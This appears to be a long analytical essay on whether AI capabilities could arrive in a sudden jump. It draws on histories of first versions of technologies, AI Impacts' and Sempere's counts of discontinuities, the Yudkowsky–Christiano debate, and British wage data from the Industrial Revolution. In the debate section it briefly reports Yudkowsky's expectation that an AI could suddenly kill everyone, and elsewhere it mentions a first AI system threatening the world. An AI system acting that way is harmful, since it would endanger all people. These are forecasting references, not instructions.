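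### Judging too early and too late

Many people badly underrated the Atlantic telegraph because they judged it by its condition in the autumn of 1858. After the cable failed, according to American Heritage, critics called its promoter, Cyrus Field, a fraud, and some suspected that the whole thing had been a fake. The public lost confidence, and Field could not raise enough money for another attempt until 1864.

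Judging the telegraph by the cable of 1866 leads to the opposite mistake. The telegraph seems to have arrived in working order, because the decade of effort before that cable is left out. The cable had snapped five times before the success of 1858, and in 1865 another one broke after the ship had laid more than a thousand miles. Someone who knows only the famous version will think that a new capability leaves no time to respond.

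In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton complains more broadly that histories of technology concentrate on invention and neglect use. One of his examples is the horse, which the German army still relied on heavily in the Second World War. The date of invention, when something became possible, doesn't show when people came to depend on it or stopped depending on what they had before.

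Another weakness of Korzekwa's examples is that all of these technologies eventually mattered. Brunel also built a railway in Devon on which air pressure pushed the trains. It worked badly, and the company abandoned it in 1848, after about a year. If nearly all first versions are poor, whether or not the technology later succeeds, then a poor first version is very weak evidence about whether AI will disappoint or progress rapidly.

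### Why the first atomic bomb worked

Korzekwa's clearest exception is the atomic bomb. American scientists exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and three weeks later an aircraft dropped another on Hiroshima. Several explanations have been offered for why this first version was so effective, and comparing the bomb with the other inventions provides a rough test of each.

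The theory behind the atomic bomb came before the device. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, could calculate in advance how much energy fission would release. By contrast, Thomas Savery patented a steam engine for pumping water in 1698, but Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of what limits the efficiency of such engines until 1824, so for more than a century engineers had to improve them largely by trial and error.

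Having a theory in advance can't be enough to explain why some first versions work well. Thomson's theory of signals came before the Atlantic cable, and Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published a theory of the laser two years before Maiman built the first one, but the first cable and the first laser were both poor. Theory didn't make the atomic bomb efficient either. Less than 2 per cent of the uranium in the Hiroshima weapon underwent fission.

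A commenter on Korzekwa's post proposed a physical explanation. Nuclear fuel holds about a million times as much energy as the same weight of chemical explosive, and a quantity below the critical mass does not explode. Designers therefore could not start with a tiny atomic bomb and work upwards, and they later needed much research to make low-yield weapons. The Hiroshima bomb was crude and inefficient but still far more powerful than any conventional bomb.

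Korzekwa accepted that last point, but replied that an easier first device would have been larger and heavier, not necessarily weaker. The designers had calculated that the simplest type of plutonium weapon would be too long for an aircraft, which is partly why they developed a more difficult design. Both explanations seem right. The physics explains why the first explosion was so large, and the need for a usable weapon explains why the bomb fitted into an aircraft.

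Money and scarce material could explain how the Manhattan Project met that need. The project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. Korzekwa values the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb at about a billion dollars, which was a strong reason not to use it up on a device that only proved the principle. Laser builders could cheaply try again, so their first attempt did not have to be useful. Yet each attempt at the Atlantic cable was expensive too, and its backers went ahead with a cable that barely worked. They had promised investors a cable by the following summer and had little money to spare, while the Manhattan Project had to deliver a weapon and could keep spending until it did.

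Secrecy is the weakest explanation, because the early steps still happened, even though they were hidden. Fermi's first controlled chain reaction, in December 1942, produced about half a watt, less than a torch bulb uses. If that reactor counts as the first version of atomic energy, the technology fits Korzekwa's pattern after all. The bomb's superiority also depends on the measure. Grace reports that it was about 4,500 times as effective as the same weight of TNT, while earlier explosives had improved only from about half as effective as TNT to twice as effective over a thousand years. But atomic bombs were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same destruction, though the cost estimates are very uncertain.

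A first version is therefore most informative when its builders needed something useful and could afford to make it, or when physics rules out a weak version. In other cases it mainly shows that the thing is possible. The time between a first version and a useful one has varied enormously:

| Technology | First version | A clearly useful version | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Savery's pump, 1698 | Engines good enough for locomotion, about 1800 | About a century |
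| Atlantic telegraph | The cable of 1858 | The cable of 1866 | 8 years |
| Laser | Maiman's laser, 1960 | Eye surgery | Less than 18 months |
| Atomic bomb | The New Mexico test, July 1945 | The Hiroshima bomb, August 1945 | 3 weeks |

A long interval between the first version of an invention and the harm it causes lowers *r*, the share of the loss that only early effort can prevent. For the atomic bomb, the interval between the first test and Hiroshima was three weeks, and only people who knew about the test could use that time to respond.

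### How people decide what came first

The century-long interval in the table's first row would shrink to 14 years if Thomas Newcomen's 1712 engine, which pumped water out of coal mines, counted as the useful version. It would grow to well over a thousand years if an ancient steam-powered device counted as the first version. A commenter on Korzekwa's post asked what anyone could learn from an interval that depends so heavily on where it starts.

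Marketing researchers have met the same problem when studying whether the first firm in a market has a lasting advantage. Earlier studies had found that pioneers typically held about 30 per cent of the market and that almost half of them led it. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, doubted these findings because the main databases left out firms that had failed and relied on surviving firms to say whether they had been early. In one database, 52 per cent of firms described themselves as pioneers.

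Golder and Tellis instead looked for books and articles from the time when each market was forming. They covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and found that several well-known pioneers had not been first:

- Many people think of Xerox as the first maker of copying machines, but 3M was selling one nine years earlier.
- Apple has a reputation as the pioneer of personal computers, though a company called MITS preceded it.
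- Goodyear gets credit for rubber and tyres because Charles Goodyear discovered how to vulcanise rubber. The company with his name started decades after his death, and Goodrich had entered the rubber business long before it.
- One earlier study had named Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter came out 14 years before it.

These examples show that people misremember pioneers, but not how often. Golder and Tellis could not measure the extent of the error because the databases were private.

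An estimated 17 of 36 true pioneers (47 per cent) failed, meaning that the brand stopped selling in its category. Another 14 categories, such as soap and flour, were too old for anyone to identify the first seller. The pioneers' average market share was 10 per cent, and only four of the 36 still led their markets. The firms that led during a market's early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and more than half were still leading.

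Golder and Tellis found a lower failure rate among well-known pioneers. In 17 categories that they selected by fixed criteria, 9 pioneers had failed (53 per cent). In seven that they selected because each had a widely acknowledged pioneer, 2 had failed (29 per cent). The numbers are small, but we would expect this difference if people tend to remember successful pioneers, or to mistake successful later firms for pioneers.

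Even this sample leaves out many failures, because Golder and Tellis studied only well-established products and so excluded pioneers of products that nobody wanted. A firm can also fail while its technology succeeds. Ampex sold the first video recorders and lost the market, but video recorders did very well. In *Pioneer advantage* (1996), Cahill argues that later firms can wait out a new product's "long useless stage" and then imitate and improve it. If so, the poor first versions that Korzekwa describes partly explain why the firms that made them are so easy to forget.

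### Whether AI will have a first version

Korzekwa offered his patterns as claims for others to test. He looked for counterexamples but made no serious statistical check, and he thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one pattern was mostly wrong. Most of his cases came from the AI Impacts search for sudden jumps in progress. Members of the public suggested many of the candidates for that search, and the researchers preferred those with a clear measure of progress. This selection favours inventions that arrived at an identifiable moment.

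A commenter objected that computers, guns and mobile phones arrived without such a moment, and that AI might do the same. Korzekwa called this "basically right" and conceded that there may be no clear first version of an AI that changes the world. The commenter also suggested that AI might resemble large ships and buildings, which people mostly make by scaling up what they already have. Korzekwa thought this less likely, because the AI capabilities that worry people are worth much more than a tall building. He added that penicillin was also valuable but went undeveloped for a decade.

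Another critic argued that anyone can find any pattern in history by choosing the technology, the dates and the measure. He recommended studying the underlying science instead. He pointed out that measurements of atomic masses early in the twentieth century would have given a better idea of the power of nuclear weapons than past improvements in explosives. This is true of the size of the explosion, but the same kind of measurement misled Szilard about beryllium, and he could not have used it to predict when somebody would find an element that sustained a chain reaction.

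If AI follows the patterns, Korzekwa expects important new capabilities to appear first in systems that are generally poor but improve very quickly. He expects researchers to keep arguing about what is feasible until somebody demonstrates it. He makes an exception for something like a multi-billion-dollar effort by a state, whose first version might already be powerful enough to threaten the world. His explanation of the bomb gives no reason to limit that exception to states. A company with enough money and a strong reason to make its first version useful could also skip the poor version.

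## Counting sudden jumps in progress across many technologies

AI Impacts began searching for sudden jumps in technological progress to learn whether AI progress might jump too. People who wait for clear evidence of danger will probably still have some years to act on it if AI improves along a steady trend, but they may have no time if AI can gain a century's worth of progress in one step. In that case *r*, the share of the loss that only early effort can avert, is higher.

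AI Impacts calls a sudden jump in a measure of progress a *discontinuity*, and sizes it by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivers at once. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the device is a 95-year discontinuity.

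The researchers reported only jumps of more than ten years of progress, and called those of more than a hundred years "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. When the data are sparse or noisy, a new record will often miss the trend line drawn through the earlier points.

The result depends heavily on the old rate, which is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers decided by eye whether past growth was linear or exponential and when the trend began. After two jumps in a row, they usually treated the faster pace as the new trend. They also subtracted the years that had passed, so a field that made no progress for a century and then caught up with its old trend all at once would have no discontinuity.

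### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed in a sudden jump. The suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, from people hoping for a cash bounty, and from searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. The researchers then looked for data and often dropped a suggestion when they found none.

By its last update in 2021, the project's main page, AI Impacts (2015), covered 38 measures of progress. Twenty of them had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 (32 per cent) had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps:

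| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 100 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second working Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
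| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

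The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace could tell, Brunel built it because he thought it was a good idea. He designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go. Its owners never filled the holds and ran it at a loss for years before selling it. It later laid the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for some forty years. Someone who had correctly expected a sudden leap in ship size in 1850 would have gained very little by preparing for it.

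Even the 400-year figure is doubtful. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships and assumed exponential growth. But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The curve had to fail eventually, but it fitted the record until then.

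The atomic bomb was a large jump whether earlier progress is treated as exponential or linear. Explosives had doubled in effectiveness only twice in the previous thousand years, and the bomb added roughly eleven more doublings. At one doubling every 500 years, that progress would have taken about 5,600 years, not far from the 7,000 that AI Impacts reports. Linear growth at the old rate would have taken about three million years. Besides the new physics, Grace points to a sharp rise in spending on explosives research.

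The 1919 flight was a jump only by some measures. In aircraft speed records from 1903 to 1976, the only jump of more than ten years was one of 19 years in 1956. Aeroplanes had become faster fairly steadily, but they could not compete for the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did, years of gradual improvement appeared in the record all at once. Grace estimates that if the Wrights' machine could have crossed the ocean in 1903 at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for liners. Someone who followed only the Atlantic record would have missed the 16 years of warning in aircraft speeds and ranges.

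### The effect of looking for abrupt cases

AI Impacts warns against treating the 32 per cent as a base rate and concluding that about one technology in three makes a huge leap. Its researchers wanted to know how easy such jumps are to find and when they happen. They deliberately looked for technologies and measures that seemed abrupt, so their collection is probably "heavily skewed in favor of having more large discontinuities". They claim at most that the 32 per cent may serve as a loose upper bound on the share of similar trends that jump.

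To illustrate how large the skew could be, suppose that 5 per cent of 1,000 technologies jump, and that people suggest half of those to researchers but only one in twenty of the others. The suggestions then include 25 of the 50 technologies that jumped and about 47 of the 950 that did not. Even though nobody has made a mistake or hidden anything, roughly 34 per cent of the technologies the researchers study will have jumped, almost seven times the true rate.

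The same arithmetic can run backwards from the observed 12 in 38. The answer depends on how much more likely people were to suggest a technology that had jumped:

| How many times likelier people were to suggest a jumper | True rate that would produce 32 per cent |
|---|---|
| No likelier | 32% |
| 2 times | 19% |
| 10 times | 4.4% |
| 50 times | 0.9% |

Nobody knows which row is right, and measuring the 38 trends more carefully would not help, because the uncertainty comes from how people chose them. The researchers seem to favour the lower rows. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) describes the base rate for all technologies as extremely low. The researchers say they know of no compelling argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, but they note that many other thinkers disagree and consider the question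 open themselves.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get around the problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's material on the history of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind. The list includes aviation and nuclear weapons, but also condoms, roller coasters, bladed weapons and perpetual motion machines. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped.

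He thought that 19 of the 50 technologies had made a sudden jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. These were in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the car, the transistor, and PCR, a method of copying DNA. He then guessed that only a third of these would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust jump, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. He suspected that the test was too strict, since the European printing press had failed it. After the press arrived, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43.

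Sempere's list is less biased than the AI Impacts collection, but his judgements are looser. He admitted that someone interested in jumps will probably see too many of them. Because he did not fix a measure in advance, he could also pick whichever aspect of a technology had changed fastest. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned several of the 12 on these grounds. Petroleum use jumped, but that happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one. Shah was more interested in whether people's ability to heat a home or travel a long distance had jumped. Another commenter doubted that the transistor was a jump, because the computing a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after 1959, when engineers invented the type Sempere had in mind.

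A researcher from the AI Impacts project replied to Sempere by explaining how they had selected their cases. From all technologies, they took those that somebody had suggested and kept the ones that looked promising after some quick research. Then they collected data, kept the jumps of more than ten years, and finally picked out those that were large and robust. The 32 per cent is the share of promising candidates that remained at the end. Sempere's 24 per cent is roughly the share of all technologies that would have become promising candidates.

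On that reading, the two figures describe different parts of one process and can be multiplied to give about 8 per cent. This suggests that Sempere's guess of a third was reasonable. The multiplication assumes that his 12 technologies resemble the candidates AI Impacts later measured.

The two projects had eight technologies in common, which allows a small check. Sempere rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps and the eighth as a possible medium one. AI Impacts found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Three out of seven is 43 per cent, so Sempere thought 32 per cent might be too low for promising candidates.

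The researcher still suspected that 8 per cent was too high for a single technology, because some of the entries on Sempere's list were very broad. Robotics, for example, covers many inventions, and a broad field is likely to contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. If a field contains twenty technologies and each has a 2 per cent chance of jumping, the chance that at least one does is 33 per cent. AI may also be a broad field, but then many of its jumps might not matter for safety. The researcher was not very worried about a sudden gain in diagnosing cancer, but was more worried about one in predicting geopolitics.

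Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to distinguish a rate of 32 per cent from one of 43 per cent. If the true rate were 32 per cent, eight cases would include exactly two jumps 28 per cent of the time and exactly three 27 per cent of the time, so three was about what he would expect. He also divided his 50 technologies into broad and narrow fields and found big jumps in 24 per cent of each group. This counts against the researcher's explanation, though the groups were small and Sempere had sorted the fields by intuition.

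He also estimated how soon a jump might come. He left out printing and counted from 1750 or from when work on the technology began, whichever was later. The first big jump came after 88 years on average, which he took to mean a chance of about 1 per cent a year for a technology that jumps at all. For AI, he raised the chance of a large, robust jump to 30 per cent and the yearly rate to 2 per cent, partly because GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, might already have been a jump. He said he had no principled method for this adjustment. His numbers imply a chance of a little over 5 per cent in a given decade, which is high enough to justify some preparation if the possible loss is very large.

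Shah accepted 24 per cent as the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history. But the argument about AI usually concerns a jump around the time when AI systems first match human intelligence, and he thought the chance of that was well below 5 per cent. Researchers had put a great deal of effort into AI over sixty years, so he expected that they had already found most of the easy gains. He also saw nothing comparable to the new physics behind the atomic bomb that would cause a jump.

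### Which precedents fit AI

Counting sudden jumps helps only if people agree that AI belongs with the technologies being counted. According to *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, Yudkowsky met the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a Discord server on 14 September 2021 to find out why they disagreed about how fast AI would advance. The discussion lasted days, others later joined, and much of it was about which precedents to use.

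Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will already be making a lot of money with a slightly worse one. Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary growth until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He said an earlier system would no doubt contain most of the same technology, but need not have a similar effect. In a nuclear reactor, for example, the reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average, but grows until something stops it if each causes 1.001.

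Yudkowsky's main precedent was the human brain. Chimpanzees have nearly all the biological machinery that humans have, but they have had far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. He also cited fission weapons, the Wright brothers, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

Christiano had an explanation for each kind of case. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every version useful, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly. The Wrights could leap ahead because few others were working on flight, since the first aeroplanes were worth so little. By the time aircraft mattered, a large industry was improving them step by step. AlphaGo surprised people because a large laboratory had entered a field previously led by individual programmers. He thought sudden jumps happen mostly in small,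 neglected fields, so AI progress should become smoother as companies spend more on it.

Yudkowsky replied that how large a field looks depends on where you draw its boundary. Aviation was tiny in 1903, but people were spending heavily on better ways to travel. Fission was a sideline in 1939, when armies were spending heavily on better weapons. Similarly, companies might invest trillions of dollars in AI while the decisive prototype comes from an odd project that few of them are funding. More examples could not settle the dispute, because the two men disagreed about the reference class. The atomic bomb is also a difficult case for Christiano's rule, because the sudden spending helped to cause the jump.

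Others in the discussion questioned whether a base rate for technologies was useful. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, compared using one to worrying that a bookshop may not have a particular book because most shops don't sell books. He argued that once you know someone is building a mind as general as a human one, you can learn almost nothing from the record of steam engines and telescopes. Shah preferred to start from the base rate and adjust it for whatever was special about AI. If one in twenty past technologies had made a comparable leap, he would start with a 5 per cent chance that AI would too.

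Against Bensinger's side, Karnofsky said that if he gave a sudden leap more than a 5 per cent chance because he could see how it might happen, he didn't know how to avoid giving the same chance to countless start-ups with plausible plans to transform an industry. Bensinger's comparison also leaves out that people come to trust a bookshop by having visited many bookshops. But human-like general intelligence has appeared only once, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what that one case showed.

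Christiano offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI, science or technology, but he and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet. Yudkowsky also expected most trends to continue until shortly before the end, so their predictions for the next few years were similar. Christiano expected income from AI coding assistants to start small and then grow smoothly, while Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

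### Smooth curves and hindsight

One commenter on Sempere's work thought the distinction between gradual and sudden progress was almost useless for thinking about AI. The commenter argued that anyone can make any change look smooth with enough hindsight, archives and freedom to choose the variables. The growth in coronavirus cases, for example, looked continuous on a graph but felt sudden to the people affected.

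The choice of time scale can also change whether progress looks sudden. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, so one could call its growth continuous. One could equally say that, on a scale of millennia, the Industrial Revolution was a sudden jump.

Sempere replied that he had not smoothed anything away like this. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each somewhat better than the last, but he still counted it as a jump because it improved so fast. If too much hindsight had made him miss some jumps, his figure of 12 in 50 would be too low.

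The commenter suggested asking instead whether a change was sudden for other large groups who had to make decisions about it. Progress in shipbuilding may have been gradual in Europe but was sudden for the Aztecs. This seems the better question for anyone trying to prepare for change. The answer depends on how fast the progress was and who could see it. AlphaGo improved in stages inside DeepMind, but the public learned how good it was when it beat the champion Lee Sedol.

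AI Impacts found that the rating of the best chess program on one long-running list rose from 1984 to 2018 without any jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It also found no such jump when AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and led much of the field to adopt its methods. But the contest had only two earlier years of results, which is a very short trend to extrapolate.

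Commenters on Sempere's post had a similar argument about GPT-3. The model seemed to continue an existing trend in how well language models predicted text, but it was ten times as large as the biggest earlier one, which Microsoft had announced only months before. One commenter added that a model could follow the trend in predicting text and still jump in reasoning or writing code, and that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. Shah noted elsewhere that language models learn arithmetic quite suddenly.

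Measuring jumps in years of progress can also make a large jump look small when a field is moving fast. One commenter imagined a secret American project that had spent about a trillion dollars on AI over five years, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. The secret project would have spent 10,000 times as much, but spending on computing for AI was growing so quickly that this would have put it slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts would not have reported it even as a small discontinuity, though a government that had allowed five years to prepare would suddenly have lost most of that time.

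## The Industrial Revolution and the earlier turn to farming

The *Great Eastern* was far ahead of rival ships but did not change how most people lived. People who expect AI to change a whole economy more often compare it with the Industrial Revolution, the period from about the 1760s to the 1830s when British industry began to replace hand work with machines and factories. Britain industrialized first and also has the best records, including English wage series that go back to the early thirteenth century. Someone who distrusts a first case can normally check it against a better-documented one. Because Britain is both the first case and the best documented, that check can't show whether it was typical.

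In *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, a 2019 paper for the United Nations, Vickers and Ziebarth studied Britain from 1770 to 1830, the United States from 1860 to 1930 and western countries from 1970 to 2000. They concentrated on developed countries partly because historical data are easier to get there, and partly because they thought it too early to judge countries still waiting for their own industrial revolution. Both reasons are sensible, but the choice leaves out nearly every place where industrialisation stalled.

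British history can support calm or alarm about AI. Living standards eventually rose far above their 1780 level, but the children of that year's weavers, and many of their grandchildren, gained little. In 2019 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey used those decades as a warning about AI. The R Street Institute is calmer, suggesting that AI may be more like the First Industrial Revolution than a "singularity" so sweeping that policymakers could do little to prepare for it.

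### Engels' pause

The alarming version rests largely on *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). Robert Allen, an economic historian at Oxford, named this period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

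Allen explains the pause as part of how industrialisation worked, using a model of the economy in which people save out of profits. New machines made capital more valuable while it was still scarce, so the return on capital rose from about 10 per cent a year to over 20. Owners reinvested their profits in more machines. By the middle of the century the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology, and wages began to rise in line with productivity.

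Other historians blame bad luck. Poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, the Corn Laws kept it expensive until 1846, and cheap American grain arrived only after 1870. Allen replies that his model reproduces both the pause and the recovery without any of these. This supports his model, but fitting one country's history doesn't rule out other explanations that also fit. The difference matters for AI because Allen's mechanism could operate again, whereas the Corn Laws were specific to that period.

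A real wage is a money wage divided by the price of what it buys, and historians have had to estimate both. Allen started from Charles Feinstein's figures for the earnings of manual workers and added 14 per cent to allow for salaried and self-employed people, which doesn't affect the growth rate because the percentage is the same every year. He then divided by a cost-of-living index. Many of the other figures exist only for scattered years, and Allen filled the gaps by interpolation, which he says makes the series artificially smooth.

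Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, adjusted earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of moving to towns. He found that the living standard of the average working-class family improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark, who disagrees, used the wages of building workers in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005). A later series of his shows real earnings rising by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840.

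Much of the gap between Feinstein and Clark comes from prices. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen built a third price index from what he considered the best parts of each, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. Clark also believes that total output grew more slowly than others think, which would make workers the main winners. Allen objects that Clark estimated incomes around 1800 partly from rents on new lettings. Rents were rising fast in wartime, so new tenants paid more than the average. This made Clark's figure for 1801 too high and later growth look too slow. Even Clark's wage series shows a pause in growth, though a milder one.

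### Other dates, prices and workers

Anyone who accepts all of Allen's figures can still reach several conclusions by choosing different dates. This table turns his annual growth rates into totals:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | +11% | +17% |
| 1800–1830 | +21% | 0% |
| 1830–1860 | +40% | +29% |
| 1860–1900 | +51% | +89% |
| 1760–1900 | +182% | +186% |

Wages grew faster than output in the first forty years and did not grow in the next thirty. Over the full 140 years, wages and output grew by almost the same proportion. Readers can cite the last row as reassurance or the second as a warning. Neither result cancels the other, because a person who was twenty in 1800 did not live to receive the gains of 1900.

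*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reworked the comparison because economists had begun to use it as a template for AI. Nicholas Crafts, who had helped to produce the output estimates that Allen used, found that Allen's method should have shown output per worker rising by 39 per cent between 1780 and 1840, rather than 46. The wage series that Allen used for most of his paper rose by 18 per cent, not 12. With newer data, output per worker rose by 38 per cent. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimated that earnings grew by 35 per cent over the same period, which would nearly close the gap between output and earnings growth. Clark's estimate of 46.5 per cent would reverse it.

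Crafts, however, kept Allen's wage data and changed the prices. If a new loom doubles the cloth a weaver makes in a day and the price of cloth halves, his employer takes in the same money as before. The employer pays him the same wage, and he can buy no more bread with it, even though output per worker has doubled when measured in cloth. The gain has gone to people who buy cloth rather than to the employer at the weaver's expense.

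Labour's share of national income is the wage bill divided by the value of output:

share = *wL* / *pY* = (*w*/*p*) / (*Y*/*L*),

where *w* is the money wage, *L* the number of workers, *p* the price of output and *Y* the quantity of output. The wage in this formula has to be divided by the price of what the country produces. Allen had to use the price of what workers bought, since nobody had yet published a good annual index of the other kind. Britain exported a great deal of cotton cloth, which was becoming much cheaper, so the two sets of prices moved apart. On Crafts' calculation, labour's share rose from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860. In Allen's data it fell to 44 per cent. Crafts' figure is also closer to an independent estimate of 58 per cent for 1856. Profits did take a larger share of national income over the period, but mostly from landlords.

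Crafts and Allen agree that workers waited a long time for substantial wage gains. In the fifty years to 1820, real earnings rose by less than 12 per cent and output per worker by about 16 per cent. Crafts concludes that there was little growth to share, partly because steam did not raise productivity much until after 1830. If he is right, we can learn little from the British case about a technology that raises productivity quickly. On Allen's account, faster progress could produce a larger surge in profits before wages rise.

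Population growth also makes the British figures hard to apply to other cases. The population grew by about 1.1 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate the older economy could have sustained without a fall in wages. Crafts estimates that in earlier times this extra growth would have reduced real wages by about 25 per cent. Workers instead earned 12 per cent more, so their wages were almost 50 per cent higher than the older pattern predicts. This was a large benefit from industry, but people at the time could not have seen it.

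Estimates of wage growth also depend on which workers are studied. Most wage historians start from the daily pay of casual labourers and assume a working year of about 250 days. Humphries and Weisdorf (2016) instead used the pay of unskilled men on annual contracts in *Unreal Wages?*, and estimated the value of their board and lodging. In their series, annual pay grows continuously after 1650. Comparing annual pay with daily pay, they infer that the working year was as short as 100 days after the Black Death and as long as 325 days in industrial times.

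A labourer's income could rise even if his daily wage did not, because he worked more days. Whether that counts as progress is partly subjective. Vickers and Ziebarth doubt that the modest gains in pay were true improvements, given the longer hours, the conditions in the mills and the higher death rates in towns. The annual series also covers only men, and employers often hired unmarried ones. It leaves out the women and children in the cotton mills, and it can't show what happened to a handloom weaver whose trade disappeared.

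### Countries that industrialised later

Later industrialisers could buy, copy or steal what Britain had worked out by trial and error. In 1789 Samuel Slater, a young mill supervisor who had memorised the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery, left England even though British law forbade skilled workers like him to emigrate. He soon had a version of the machinery running in Rhode Island.

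The World Bank's *World Development Report* for 1991 compared how long countries took to double their output per person. Britain took 58 years from 1780, the United States 47 from 1839, Japan 34 from 1885 and South Korea 11 from 1966. The British figure now looks too short, since newer estimates show that output per worker had grown by only 38 per cent by 1840. Such long delays seem to occur mainly in the first country to industrialize.

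A long pause in wage growth does not seem essential to industrialisation either. Real wages in South Korean manufacturing more than tripled between 1970 and 1990. But unlike Britain, South Korea had modern medicine, foreign markets and a century of other countries' engineering to draw on, so the comparison can't separate the effect of industrialising after another country from the effect of starting in the 1960s.

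This set of countries also has survivorship bias. Egypt's ruler Muhammad Ali set up cotton mills with European machinery in the early nineteenth century, and most had closed by the end of the 1840s. Egypt doesn't appear in lists of how quickly successful countries doubled their income. Borrowed machines made fast growth possible, but those lists can't show how often countries that borrowed them succeeded.

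The history of labour law partly supports the idea that later countries can copy protections as well as machines, but an example evidently helped only where a government wanted to follow it. Britain restricted the work of some children in cotton mills in 1802 but did not create a paid factory inspectorate until 1833. Prussia limited child labour in factories in 1839, at an early stage of its industrialisation. Japan had several European laws to copy, yet it did not pass a general factory act until 1911 or bring it into force until 1916.

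Bad health in growing towns is more likely to have come with industry itself, at least before sewers and clean water. American army records seem to show men becoming shorter in the decades before the Civil War, though incomes were rising. But this evidence may suffer from selection bias. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, point out that the American army relied heavily on volunteers. As civilian jobs improved, the men who still enlisted may have come from poorer and shorter families.

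For AI, then, Britain's slow growth and late regulation are most relevant to whoever meets a problem first. A country that adopts AI after others have found the dangers may be able to copy a solution, unless a danger reaches every country at once.

### Spreading a technology and inventing it

In a 2022 Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries. In the usual account, it rises by dominating a few new industries, such as cotton in the early nineteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth. Ding thinks that going first matters less than people suppose, and that the U.S. and Chinese governments are both learning the wrong lesson from history.

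One of his examples is Henry Cort's process for making cheap wrought iron, which Britain developed in the late 1700s. Iron goods never made up a large share of British exports, and the process did not bring in large monopoly profits. Its main effect on growth began only around 1815, after it had encouraged precision machining and wider use of iron machinery.

His other main example is the United States between 1870 and 1914. Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science and built sophisticated machine tools, but American firms used such tools in far more industries, to make products from interchangeable parts. Ding attributes this to the American supply of ordinary engineers. Under the Morrill Act, the federal government supported a land-grant university in every state, and the number of American universities rose from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades. Britain trained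 too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but gave them too much theory and too little contact with factories.

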